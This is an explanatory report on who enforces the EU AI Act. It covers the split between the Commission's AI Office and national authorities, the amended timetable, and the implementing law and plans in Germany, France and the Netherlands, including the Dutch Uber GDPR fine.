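# Who enforces the EU AI Act in Germany, France, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries

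## How to work out which authority is responsible for an AI system

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act bans a few uses of AI, called prohibited practices, such as social scoring (rating people by their behaviour or personal traits). It places detailed duties on high-risk systems, which are either systems in sensitive fields such as recruitment and policing (listed in Annex III) or safety parts of products that other EU laws already regulate (listed in Annex I). Lighter disclosure duties, called transparency obligations, apply to chatbots, deepfakes and other AI-generated content. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Google's Gemini 3, which developers can build into many systems. Most duties fall on providers, who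 develop a system or have it developed and market it under their own name, and on deployers, who use it in their work.

The European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while the 27 member states enforce most of the rest through authorities they choose. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, describes this as a hybrid model in which the national side dominates, and mentions researchers' concern that enforcement could be uneven. Which authority is responsible for a particular system depends on whether the case belongs to the Commission or a country, whether the rule applies yet, what kind of authority the rule requires, and whether the country has given that authority any powers.

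Four everyday systems show how far the answers can differ:

- A private employer buys software that reads CVs and ranks the applicants. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, so the tool is high-risk.
- A bank uses a model to score consumers who apply for loans. Credit scoring of individuals is also on the list.
- A police force uses face recognition to find people in camera footage. Searching recordings is a high-risk use. Identifying people live in public places is a prohibited practice, with narrow exceptions.
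- A shop's website has a chatbot that does not tell customers it is a machine. This is not a high-risk system, but the silence breaches the transparency obligations unless the fact is obvious anyway.

### AI Office or national authority?

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act. No national authority has the same role for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

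AI systems are harder to place, because many of them run on a general-purpose model and the company behind the model may or may not have made the system too. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act in force since 27 July 2026, redrew the line. (Its official text is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).) Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises:

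- systems based on a general-purpose model, where the same provider, or providers in the same corporate group, developed both the model and the system;
- systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, or that are one themselves. The Commission designates these services under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

This competence began on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

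National authorities keep control of some AI systems even when the same provider is responsible for both the model and the system. These exceptions cover systems related to Annex I products (such as medical devices), safety systems in critical infrastructure, systems for the administration of justice, systems that police forces or border authorities provide, and systems that financial institutions provide in direct connection with their financial services. The financial exception requires the institution to be the system's provider, so it covers a scoring model that a bank develops for itself but apparently not one that it buys from the developer of a general-purpose model. None of these exceptions extends to the large platforms and search engines.

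Even where the AI Office is competent, it supervises only the provider and other companies in the provider's corporate group. National authorities supervise deployers outside the group. For example, if a company trains a general-purpose model and sells a CV-screening tool based on it, the AI Office supervises that company, and a national authority supervises the employer that uses the tool. If a software firm builds the same tool on a model licensed from another company, the national authority supervises both the software firm and the employer.

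Which authority is responsible for the shop's chatbot depends on the same point, except that only the provider has a duty to disclose. If the developer of the underlying model also supplies the finished chatbot, the AI Office handles the missing notice. A shop that commissions a chatbot and runs it under its own name may itself count as the provider, in which case the national authority would be responsible.

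If a national authority has good reason to suspect a breach in a case that the AI Office is responsible for, it can send the Office a reasoned request to look into it. The Office then has at most four months to either announce that it will use its powers or explain why it won't. Its powers include inspecting business premises and imposing fines, as well as penalty payments of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. The European Data Protection Supervisor, rather than the AI Office or national authorities, oversees the use of AI by the EU's own institutions.

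### Is the rule in force yet?

The Omnibus moved several dates, so many older guides to the Act now give the wrong ones. The timetable as of December 2026 is as follows.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices in the original Act | 2 February 2025 |
| Transparency obligations | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
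| New bans on AI-made intimate imagery without consent and on child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, points out that the four extra months for older generative systems applied only to marking, not to the other transparency obligations, including those on systems that interact directly with people. The shop's chatbot has therefore had to comply since August.

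The new bans cover more than purpose-made "nudification" apps. A provider also breaks the law by marketing a system that lacks reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material. A user breaks the law only by using a system to generate it.

The Omnibus postponed the Annex III rules by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to December 2027. In its preamble, EU lawmakers gave two main reasons: the technical standards were late, and member states had been slow to designate national authorities. Until December 2027 nobody can enforce the Act's high-risk duties against the CV-screening tool or the credit-scoring model, though data protection and anti-discrimination law already apply to both.

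The high-risk rules do not cover a system that was on the market or in use before they start to apply, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A CV-screening tool on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. That deadline covers an older police system that searches recordings, but the ban on live identification already applies.

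By 2 August 2027, each country must have at least one regulatory sandbox running, either its own or one shared with other countries. A sandbox is a supervised programme in which firms test AI systems with an authority's guidance.

### Which kind of authority?

A market surveillance authority handles most complaints and investigations. This national body checks AI systems on the market or in use, orders corrections and can impose or seek fines. For high-risk systems, it can demand the provider's documentation and training data. It can also demand source code, but only if it needs the code to judge compliance and has exhausted other checks or found them insufficient. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to the authority, and the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page describes such complaints as essential to effective enforcement.

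A country may have one market surveillance authority or a dozen. Article 70 requires one of them to serve as the single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other countries. The *Single Point of Contact* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, describes it as the central contact for the AI Office and other member states' authorities. The single point of contact is the sensible place to start for someone who cannot tell which authority is responsible.

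The notifying authority, which Article 28 governs, works at an earlier stage. It approves and monitors notified bodies, the organisations that certify that a system meets the Act's requirements, but does not examine AI systems itself. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that maintains a guide to the Act, notes that outside certification applies only to some biometric systems and to products for which EU product law already requires it. The notifying authority is therefore not the right contact for a job applicant who thinks a CV-screening tool has treated them unfairly.

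The fundamental-rights bodies covered by Article 77, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, do not enforce the AI Act, but they can obtain documents created under it when they need them for their own work. Since the Omnibus, they send their requests to the market surveillance authority, which must hand over the documents and, where necessary, get them from the provider or deployer first. An equality body that already has the power under another law to question an employer directly keeps that power.

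Countries do not have a free hand in choosing market surveillance authorities for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 74* page, which carries the amended text, contains three defaults:

- For AI in products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices or toys, the authority that already polices the product also polices the AI. A country may choose another if it ensures coordination.
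- For AI that regulated financial institutions use in direct connection with their services, it is the financial supervisor. This covers the bank's credit scoring. Again a country may choose differently.
- For AI in policing, border control, justice and elections, it must be a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. Here the Act allows no departure, and supervision must not interfere with courts in their judicial work.

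The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, so the requirements for AI in machines will come through the EU's machinery law instead, by 2 August 2028.

These defaults leave large gaps. Article 74 names no authority for recruitment tools, so each country decides who supervises the software employers use. The defaults also do not cover chatbots or prohibited practices, because they apply only to high-risk systems. Oddly, the Act therefore requires an independent authority to supervise police use of face recognition on recordings, while national law determines who supervises banned live use. A country can close that gap by giving both tasks to the same authority, but it must do so expressly.

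### Has the country given the authority legal powers?

An EU regulation binds companies directly, without any national statute, so the provider of the shop's chatbot has had to ensure disclosure in every member state since 2 August 2026. But Article 70 of the Act leaves each country to choose its own authorities, and Article 99 requires each country to lay down its own rules on penalties. Each country therefore needs an implementing law that settles which body may open a case, who decides on a fine and how a company can appeal. Without one, a company can still be in breach of the Act, but there may be no authority with the power to stop or punish the breach under it. An existing regulator may still be able to act under another law, such as the General Data Protection Regulation.

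Article 99 caps the fines for companies, using whichever of two figures is higher:

- €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices;
- €15 million or 3% for breaches of the main duties on high-risk systems and of the transparency obligations;
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

Small and medium-sized firms face the lower figure instead. The Omnibus extended this relief to somewhat larger companies, known as "small mid-caps", except for prohibited practices. Each country decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so the ceilings are a poor guide to the fines a police force risks.

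Countries had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities, and most missed the deadline. Six weeks later, Euronews (2025) reported that Ireland, which had named some 15 authorities, was presenting itself as one of the few states fully ready. By 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted nine member states that had designated both market surveillance and notifying authorities. Another 12 had made partial progress, with a bill, an announcement or a single appointment, and six had designated no one. Of the nine, Italy, Slovenia and Finland had laws that took effect only after the deadline, so at most six of the 27 can have been ready on time. Germany's implementing law followed on 29 July 2026. All 27 had listed their fundamental-rights bodies, which was simpler because they only had to name existing institutions.

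In March 2026, however, Marcelin found single points of contact for only eight of the 27 member states on the official list. There were still eight in April, three of which (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) the European Commission marked as awaiting final national adoption. The entries for Germany, France, the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland and Sweden were blank, even though Denmark's implementing law had been in force since the day of the deadline and Finland's since 1 January 2026. Latvia had an entry, although the Future of Life Institute still counted its designations as incomplete two months later. The list is therefore poor evidence of whether a country has an authority and whether that authority has powers, so one has to read the national law.

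## Germany: the Bundesnetzagentur and the authorities beside it

Germany implements the AI Act through the KI-Marktüberwachungs-und-Innovationsförderungs-Gesetz (KI-MIG), or AI Market Surveillance and Innovation Promotion Act. The federal cabinet adopted the bill on 11 February 2026, the Bundestag (the federal parliament) passed it on 11 June, and the Bundesrat, where the 16 state governments sit, cleared it on 10 July. The law took effect on 29 July, a day after its publication, according to *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026), an overview by the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

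Germany was almost a year late in setting up enforcement, but every sector now has an authority with legal powers over private companies. The gaps are in the public sector, where much depends on the 16 states.

The binding text is the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), as published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, the federal law gazette. The government's bill is the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), and the amendments are in the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

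The table lists the main bodies. It names the heads who gave evidence to the Bundestag's digital committee on 23 March 2026, according to the committee's report on the bill, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). BaFin, the financial supervisor, did not give evidence.

| Body | Head | Role under the AI Act | Section of the KI-MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
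| Bundesnetzagentur (Federal Network Agency) | Klaus Müller | Market surveillance authority by default, single point of contact, complaints office | 2(1), 6, 8 |
| AI market surveillance chamber, inside the Bundesnetzagentur | Klaus Müller, ex officio | High-risk systems in policing, border control, justice and elections, except where state bodies use them | 2(5), 4 |
| BaFin (Federal Financial Supervisory Authority) | – | AI directly connected with regulated finance | 2(3) |
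| Existing product regulators | Various | AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2(2), 3(1) |
| State authorities | Depends on the state | AI of state and municipal bodies; some AI of media providers | 2(6), 2(8) |
| BSI (Federal Office for Information Security) | Claudia Plattner | Notifying authority for biometric systems, for the time being | 3(2) |
| Federal Commissioner for Data Protection | Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider | Involvement in cases that touch data protection | 9(4) |

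### Private companies

Section 2 makes the Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates energy, telecoms, post and railways, the market surveillance authority for every AI system that the law does not assign to another body. No exception covers recruitment, so the private employer's CV-screening tool falls to the Bundesnetzagentur. The shop's chatbot does too, unless the AI Office supervises its provider. The Bundesnetzagentur can already act on the chatbot's missing notice, but the high-risk duties for the CV tool don't start until December 2027. When the law took effect, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced that it would monitor AI in workers' management, critical infrastructure and education, and enforce the transparency obligations and the bans within its own remit.

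Germany follows the Act's default for AI in products under Section A of Annex I and leaves enforcement to the existing product regulators, which are often state authorities. The Bundesrat wanted the Bundesnetzagentur to handle these cases instead, to avoid duplicating expertise at federal and state level. The government refused. In its reply, printed with the Bundesrat's objections in the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026), it argued that nobody can judge the risk of an AI system separately from the toy or medical device that contains it, and that companies want to keep the contacts they know.

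The product regulators also enforce the bans and the transparency obligations for these products. The Bundesrat's objection seems stronger here. Medical device inspectors know a lot about device safety, but the states would have to hire or train people to judge whether a system manipulates its users. The government rejected the objection, again arguing that each company should deal with one authority per product.

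BaFin is responsible for an AI system if the system has a direct connection with a regulated financial activity and the company is on a list of 25 types of supervised firm, including banks, insurers, payment companies and crypto-asset service providers. A bank's credit scoring meets both conditions. If the same bank buys a CV-screening tool, the Bundesnetzagentur supervises that tool. BaFin remains responsible even for large banks that the European Central Bank supervises.

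The wording covers systems that a listed firm markets, puts into service or uses, so BaFin also appears to be responsible for a scoring model that the bank buys from a software company. Insurance intermediaries and mortgage brokers who work under an ordinary trade licence remain under the Bundesnetzagentur because of a sentence the Bundestag committee added to the bill.

The Bundesrat wanted to delete the word "direct", which would have brought more of a bank's AI under BaFin. It pointed out that banks also use AI for internal risk management and financial control, where the connection with lending is less obvious. The government told the Bundestag that with this change BaFin would need expertise far outside financial supervision, and that the AI Act requires a direct connection. This requirement is easy to apply to credit scoring and recruitment, but not to internal risk models. The government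 expected practice to settle such borderline cases quickly.

When media providers use AI for journalistic or advertising purposes in their media services, supervision belongs to authorities under state law, which the Bundesnetzagentur identifies as the state media authorities. The public international broadcaster Deutsche Welle has its own supervisory arrangements.

### State bodies and the dispute over fragmentation

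When a state or municipal body markets or uses an AI system, section 2(6) of the KI-MIG leaves supervision to the authority designated by state law. If a city administration buys the CV-screening tool, the Bundesnetzagentur therefore does not supervise how the city uses it. The KI-MIG does not name the state authorities or set a deadline for the states to designate them.

The criticism of fragmentation is strongest here. The Bundesrat feared that separate state authorities would interpret the Act differently, examine the same system several times and compete for scarce specialists. Its clearest example was tax software, where one state develops a program for all the others, so up to 16 authorities could each assess the same code. The Bundesrat proposed that the assessment in the developing state should bind the rest. It also proposed a clause allowing states to transfer supervision to a federal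 authority by treaty. The government promised to examine both ideas, but neither is in the law as published in the Bundesgesetzblatt.

The government's main defence is constitutional. It told the Bundestag that it seriously doubted whether a federal authority may supervise AI in state bodies. It rejected a 12-month transition period for the states for the same reason, because the Bundesnetzagentur would have taken over supervision by default during that period. Yet the Bundesnetzagentur announced on 29 July that states may delegate supervision to it. Section 2(6) does not expressly allow this, so a state would presumably need another legal basis.

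Industry had raised a similar concern on the day of the cabinet's decision. Bitkom's *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026), a press release from the digital industry association, described a complex structure with responsibilities spread widely across federal, state and sectoral authorities. In the committee, the far-right AfD counted six federal and 16 state authorities. These totals overstate how many authorities most private firms deal with. A software company outside finance, media and regulated products deals only with the Bundesnetzagentur. However, one that sells to public bodies in several states may have to answer questions from several authorities about the same product.

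To reduce fragmentation, the law sets up a coordination and competence centre at the Bundesnetzagentur. The centre advises other authorities on complex decisions when they ask, works towards common answers to legal questions and can set up a joint federal-state committee on AI. During the bill's passage, the Bundestag also allowed it to offer training and general recommendations for inspections on its own initiative. But the centre cannot give a state authority binding instructions, so if two states disagree about the same system, it can only try to persuade them. The government attributes this limit to the constitutional ban on "mixed administration", which keeps federal and state responsibilities apart.

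### Police, borders and courts

Most police officers in Germany work for the states. When a state force uses face recognition to search camera footage, the authority responsible under that state's law supervises it. A special chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur supervises the same use by the Federal Police, who guard borders and railway stations. The chamber also covers high-risk systems in border control, justice and elections. A company that sells the software to a state force is not a state body, so the chamber appears to supervise the company while the state authority supervises the force.

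The AI Act's requirement for an independent authority for such systems also applies to the German states. A state could meet it by choosing its data protection authority, but could not simply give the job to the interior ministry that runs its police.

The chamber consists of the president of the Bundesnetzagentur, who chairs it, and the agency's two vice-presidents. They decide by majority and may not take instructions from anyone. Agency staff answer only to the chamber's members while working for it. The chamber must report to the Bundestag by 31 March each year, starting in 2027 with a report on 2026.

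The chamber can examine the face recognition system, but it cannot review whether the police met the legal conditions for using it in a particular case or whether the order to use it was lawful.

It is less clear which authority is responsible for live identification. Section 2(5) gives the chamber only high-risk systems, so on a literal reading a banned live search by the Federal Police would fall to the Bundesnetzagentur's ordinary staff, who lack the chamber's protection from instructions. The Bundestag committee's report supports a broader reading, because it describes enforcing the bans as part of the job of every authority under section 2. This uncertainty does not affect state police forces, because section 2(6) covers all their AI systems.

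The most serious legal dispute about the KI-MIG is whether the chamber is independent enough. Because the chamber is not a data protection authority, it must meet the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of the EU directive on data protection in law enforcement. The Bundesrat doubted that it does. It asked the government to consider involving the data protection authorities and warned that the European Commission could otherwise take Germany to court. In the committee, the Left objected that the chamber and the agency's leadership are the same people. The Greens wanted an independent office modelled on the one that enforces the EU's Digital Services Act in Germany.

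The government replied in the Bundestag that it had examined the question thoroughly and that the chamber, which acts "völlig unabhängig" (completely independently), meets the conditions. This answers the point about instructions but not the one about the double role. According to the Bundestag bill, the Digital Ministry supervises the part of the Bundesnetzagentur that received the new AI posts, so the same three people run an agency under ministerial supervision and sit on a chamber that must be free of it. The directive also forbids members of a supervisory authority to hold an incompatible occupation. Whether leading the agency counts as one is unresolved, and only the EU's Court of Justice could settle it definitively.

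Federal tax authorities have their own exception. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that one of them is breaking the AI Act in its tax work, it needs the Finance Ministry's agreement before using its enforcement powers. It can set the ministry a deadline, but if the two have not agreed by then, the case passes to the ministry, which can therefore take over a case against its own tax administration by withholding agreement. The Bundestag extended the rule to the VBL, a pension institution for public employees that the ministry also oversees.

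### Who approves the certifiers

Section 3 names the notifying authorities. For products under Section A of Annex I, they are the bodies that already approve certifiers under product law. For biometric systems, the notifying authority will be the market surveillance authority that Germany has to name under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Until then, the BSI, the federal cybersecurity agency, has this role. Germany's national accreditation body, the DAkkS, assesses and monitors the certifiers of biometric systems, while the BSI authorises those certifiers.

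Section 3(2) makes the BSI the notifying authority only for systems under point 1 of Annex III, the entry on biometrics. Some law-firm summaries wrongly describe it as the notifying authority for all high-risk systems. The Bundesrat thought the limit to biometrics left a gap for the rest of Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The government told the Bundestag that there is no gap, because the AI Act lets providers of those systems assess their own systems. A provider that wants an outside certificate anyway can get one from an organisation without notified status.

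As its second temporary task, the BSI informs the responsible market surveillance authority if it suspects that a high-risk system fails the Act's cybersecurity requirements. That authority then decides whether to act.

### What data protection authorities keep

The KI-MIG gives data protection authorities no market surveillance role, although a state may assign one to its own authority. Data protection authorities keep all their powers under data protection law, so they can already intervene if the CV-screening tool processes applicants' data unlawfully.

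Under section 9(4), market surveillance authorities must involve the federal and state data protection authorities in cases that touch on data protection authorities' work. The law does not define this involvement and gives the data protection authorities no veto. The Greens proposed that the data protection authorities issue binding guidelines for market surveillance authorities on data protection questions, but the Bundestag committee voted down the motion containing this proposal. The data protection authorities have a more definite role in the Bundesnetzagentur's regulatory sandbox, where they assess whether a project meets the AI Act's conditions for reusing personal data.

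### Powers, fines and complaints

All of Germany's market surveillance authorities have the powers in the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, including the powers to inspect without notice, take samples and reverse-engineer them. The KI-MIG allows them to conduct inspections and examine samples remotely, for example through a programming interface, and to bring in outside technical help. They may enter business premises only during normal working hours, except to prevent urgent danger.

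A company that challenges a BaFin order must comply while the case is pending. The same applies to certain orders on radio equipment and medical devices. The law has no such rule for the Bundesnetzagentur's orders on, say, a chatbot, so a legal challenge may delay them.

The authorities issue fines themselves. The ceilings in the AI Act apply directly to most serious breaches. The KI-MIG adds a ceiling of €50,000 for several offences that Article 99 leaves to national law, such as withholding required documents from an authority, skipping a fundamental rights impact assessment or failing to explain an AI-assisted decision to the person affected. Most of these duties concern high-risk systems, so the €50,000 ceiling will matter little before December 2027.

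No authority can fine a public body, so enforcement against a police force or a tax office relies on orders and political pressure. Before taking measures against a public body, the market surveillance authority must inform the office that oversees it and give that office a chance to comment. In an emergency, the market surveillance authority can act without waiting for comments, unless the public body is a law enforcement authority.

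Anyone can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur about a breach of the AI Act, whichever authority is responsible. It passes the complaint on if necessary and tells the complainant which market surveillance authority has it. Authorities that receive complaints directly must send the Bundesnetzagentur a copy, which should give it an overview of problems across the country. The law sets no deadline for dealing with a complaint, although the Greens asked for one. The KI-MIG also extends Germany's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the AI Act at work.

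### The announced approach and the staff to carry it out

Klaus Müller, the president of the Bundesnetzagentur, has presented the agency as a helper at least as much as an enforcer. In the agency's announcement of 29 July, he promised to protect safety and fundamental rights while promoting innovation, and called the agency "an enabler and point of contact for the whole AI ecosystem". The announcement gives no enforcement priorities, such as which bans or industries inspectors will look at first.

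The Bundesnetzagentur already runs an AI Service Desk, which offers guidance, mainly for small firms, including an online tool that gives a first estimate of a system's risk level. The agency must also set up at least one regulatory sandbox, with priority access for small firms, start-ups, universities and research institutes. Other authorities, including those of the states, may run their own. Companies that want to test a high-risk system in real conditions outside a sandbox need approval from the market surveillance authority, but if it doesn't respond within 30 days, they may treat the test as approved.

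The Bundestag bill estimated that the Bundesnetzagentur would need 43 posts, about 33 for specialist work and 10 for support. It planned another 13 at the BSI and eight at ZITiS, the technical service agency for the federal security authorities. The number of people actually working in these posts may be lower. The AfD attacked the 43 posts as bureaucracy, while the Greens argued that supervision would lack resources.

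The bill's estimate of the total cost to public administration was about €49 million a year, including some €33 million for the states and municipalities. It put their one-off costs at only €28,000, which the Bundesrat called unrealistic. The government stood by the figure, saying it had extrapolated from states that carry out 76.5% of all state market surveillance. It also declined to reimburse the states, arguing that under the constitution each level of government pays for its own tasks. The €28,000 looks low for a law that requires the states to find or create supervisors for their own police, schools and town halls.

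The government must review the whole structure within 18 months of the law's start, by the end of January 2028, and again within three years. The high-risk rules for Annex III will have applied for less than two months by the first deadline. The first review can cover how the authorities handled chatbots, deepfakes and prohibited practices, but it will come too early to judge how they supervise recruitment, credit scoring or most police systems.

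## France and the Netherlands: planned authorities and present powers

France and the Netherlands have each published a plan for enforcing the AI Act. Neither country had turned its plan into law by mid-2026, when Germany was completing its own law. The Dutch plan still lacked long-term funding in November. Without a national law, the authorities in the table can act against AI only under older laws, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

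| Body | What it is | Planned role under the AI Act | Legal status of that role |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNIL | French data protection authority | Market surveillance authority for 15 uses of AI | Ministry scheme of September 2025, not law by mid-2026 |
| DGCCRF | French directorate for competition, consumer affairs and fraud control | Market surveillance authority for 14 uses; coordination of operations | Same scheme |
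| AP | Dutch data protection authority, chaired by Geert Potjewijd | Nearly all bans and transparency obligations, most of Annex III; joint coordination | Draft law of April 2026 |
| RDI | Dutch inspectorate for digital infrastructure | Single point of contact, some infrastructure and radio equipment; joint coordination | Same draft |

### France: seventeen authorities and no bill

France had not formally designated its market surveillance authorities by mid-2026. The Direction générale des Entreprises (DGE), the economy ministry's enterprise directorate, published a scheme for them on 9 September 2025, five weeks after the EU deadline. *EU AI Act Implementation*, an early 2026 article on AI-Regulation.com, counts 17 market surveillance authorities in the scheme. The CNIL would cover 15 uses of AI, the DGCCRF 14 and Arcom, the audiovisual and digital regulator, seven. The others would cover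 one to three uses each, and most already carry out market surveillance under other laws.

The scheme creates no new authority, so most companies would deal with a regulator they already know. But the DGCCRF and Arcom would share oversight of almost all the AI uses assigned to them with at least one other authority, so a company could face two regulators over one system. Germany avoids much of this overlap by giving the Bundesnetzagentur everything the law does not assign elsewhere.

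Within the economy ministry, the DGCCRF would coordinate the authorities' operations, while the DGE would handle strategy and represent France on the AI Board, where the member states coordinate their application of the Act. Neither is independent of the government, which the Act permits because it requires special independence only for policing, border control, justice and elections. Still, the CNIL, an independent authority with the longest list of AI uses to supervise, would work within a system that a ministry coordinates.

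The most practical part of the scheme is a shared pool of technical experts. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, and PEReN, a state centre of expertise on digital platforms, would help all 17 authorities examine AI systems. A regulator that supervises only one or two uses of AI can hardly justify its own team of machine-learning engineers, who are also hard to recruit.

The government first put the designations in the "DDADUE" bill of November 2025, which adapts French law to various EU rules, but removed them before the bill went to parliament. The news service Contexte, cited in *EU AI Act Implementation*, linked the removal to pressure from deadlines for transposing EU law. The scheme therefore remains a ministry's statement of intent. It cannot give the DGCCRF the power to fine anyone over a chatbot, and parliament could still divide the work differently.

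### The CNIL's existing powers and the Uber fine

The CNIL can already deal with many complaints about AI under the GDPR, which applies whenever a system processes personal data. It has published guidance on how developers can comply with the GDPR when they build and train AI systems. A company that follows this guidance has not necessarily met its duties under the AI Act.

The largest recent case about automated decisions began at the CNIL, but its Dutch counterpart, the AP, imposed the fine. According to the CNIL's *Décisions automatisées*, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained to the CNIL in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers and added to the complaint in 2021. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main European base leads cross-border cases. Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, so the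 AP took over the case and worked with the CNIL.

On 21 August 2026 the AP announced a fine of €824,990,000. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, ranked it as the second-largest penalty ever under European privacy law. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* gives two grounds:

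- Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect a person. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers whom they suspected of fraud or whose ratings were too low, and permanently removed drivers whose ratings stayed low.
- Article 13, on information. Uber did not tell drivers enough about these automatic decisions.

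Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human" (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). Uber has stopped the practices and appealed. As of early October, the courts had not given a final ruling.

The AI Act played no part in the case, but it could matter in a similar one after December 2027 because Annex III lists the management of workers. A GDPR case would depend on whether a person had really reviewed the decision, while an AI Act case could also examine how the provider had designed and tested the system.

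### The Netherlands: a draft law without long-term funding

The Netherlands has a draft implementing law, but no Dutch authority has powers under the AI Act yet. The government presented the draft in a letter to the lower house on 20 April 2026 (Tweede Kamer, *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie*, 2026) and opened a six-week public consultation. The state secretary for economic affairs wrote that the government had accepted a late start to design supervision carefully. The authorities will get their formal task and powers only after both houses of parliament approve the law and it takes effect.

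A lack of funding may delay the bill further. According to the letter, the government can submit it to parliament only after the Council of State has given its advice and the bill has full funding. On 17 November three MPs pointed out that the government had reserved no money for this supervision from 2028. In their motion, the Tweede Kamer's *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s. over inventariseren wat nodig* (2026), they ask the government to work out, before the spring budget of 2027, what the authorities need. If the government settles the funding only then, the law is unlikely to take effect before the second half of 2027.

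The plan is based on advice from the AP and the RDI, which consulted the other supervisors. The final version, *Eindadvies Inrichting AI toezicht Nederland* (RDI, 2024), dates from November 2024. It urged the supervisors to start preparing while the government was still writing the law, because the Act was already in force and its deadlines were fixed. The government adopted most of the advice but took another 17 months to publish a draft of the law.

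### How the AP and the RDI would divide the work

The draft provides for ten market surveillance authorities. The AP would have by far the broadest task, covering nearly all the bans and transparency obligations and most of Annex III, including biometrics, education, recruitment, public benefits, policing, migration and elections. The government argues that these fields have no obvious supervisor, and that if they were divided among several bodies, each would have to build up the same expertise in AI.

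The RDI would supervise AI in radio equipment on its own and AI in critical infrastructure together with the ILT, the transport inspectorate. It would also be the single point of contact, so someone who does not know where to turn would start there, although the AP would handle most cases. The draft law, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, gives the RDI's tasks to the economy minister because the RDI is part of the ministry.

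The other authorities are mostly existing sector supervisors:

- The AFM, which oversees conduct in financial markets, and De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the central bank, would supervise financial institutions.
- The NVWA (food and consumer products), the Labour Inspectorate, the IGJ (health care) and the ILT would keep their Annex I products, such as toys, lifts, medical devices and pleasure boats.
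- The procurator general at the Supreme Court would supervise AI in most courts, and the chair of the Council of State's administrative law division would do so for that division.

The court supervisors would have few enforcement powers because, to protect judicial independence, the draft does not let them use its inspection powers or impose fines. As a result, the chair of the administrative law division would supervise his or her own division's AI.

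The letter and the draft law differ slightly on finance. For financial institutions, the letter assigns the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people to the AFM alone, while the draft also lists DNB as an authority for the bans. For the transparency obligations, the letter lists both authorities and the draft lists only the AFM. A later ministerial order is to set which companies each authority supervises, so a bank cannot yet tell exactly which of the two would supervise it.

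The Netherlands needs a new notifying authority only for biometric systems. The economy minister would take that role, with RDI staff doing the work. For Annex I products, the ministers who already approve certifiers would continue to do so. Biometric systems for the police, immigration and asylum authorities are an exception. When such a system needs outside certification, Article 43 of the AI Act requires the market surveillance authority to certify it, so the AP would do this.

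The draft handles police face recognition more neatly than the German law because one independent authority, the AP, would supervise both the search of recordings and live identification. The economy minister could issue policy rules on how the AP runs its part of the regulatory sandbox and cooperates with other supervisors, but not for high-risk systems in policing, migration or elections.

The draft separates AI supervision from privacy supervision within the AP. A board member other than the chair would be responsible for the AI Act, and no decision under the Act would be valid without that member's vote in favour. The staff would also be separate, except for support services. The government wants the two kinds of supervision to have equal standing. The separation should keep AI work from becoming a branch of privacy law, but the voting rule would give one person a veto over every AI decision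 by the country's main AI supervisor.

### Powers and fines in the draft

The Dutch draft would give inspectors some unusually strong powers. They could buy or test an AI system under a false identity if they wrote a report explaining why this was necessary. With permission from an examining magistrate, they could enter a home without the occupant's consent. If a system posed a serious risk and nothing else worked, they could order a website to remove content or display a warning, also with a magistrate's permission. The draft forbids orders that would block or filter internet traffic.

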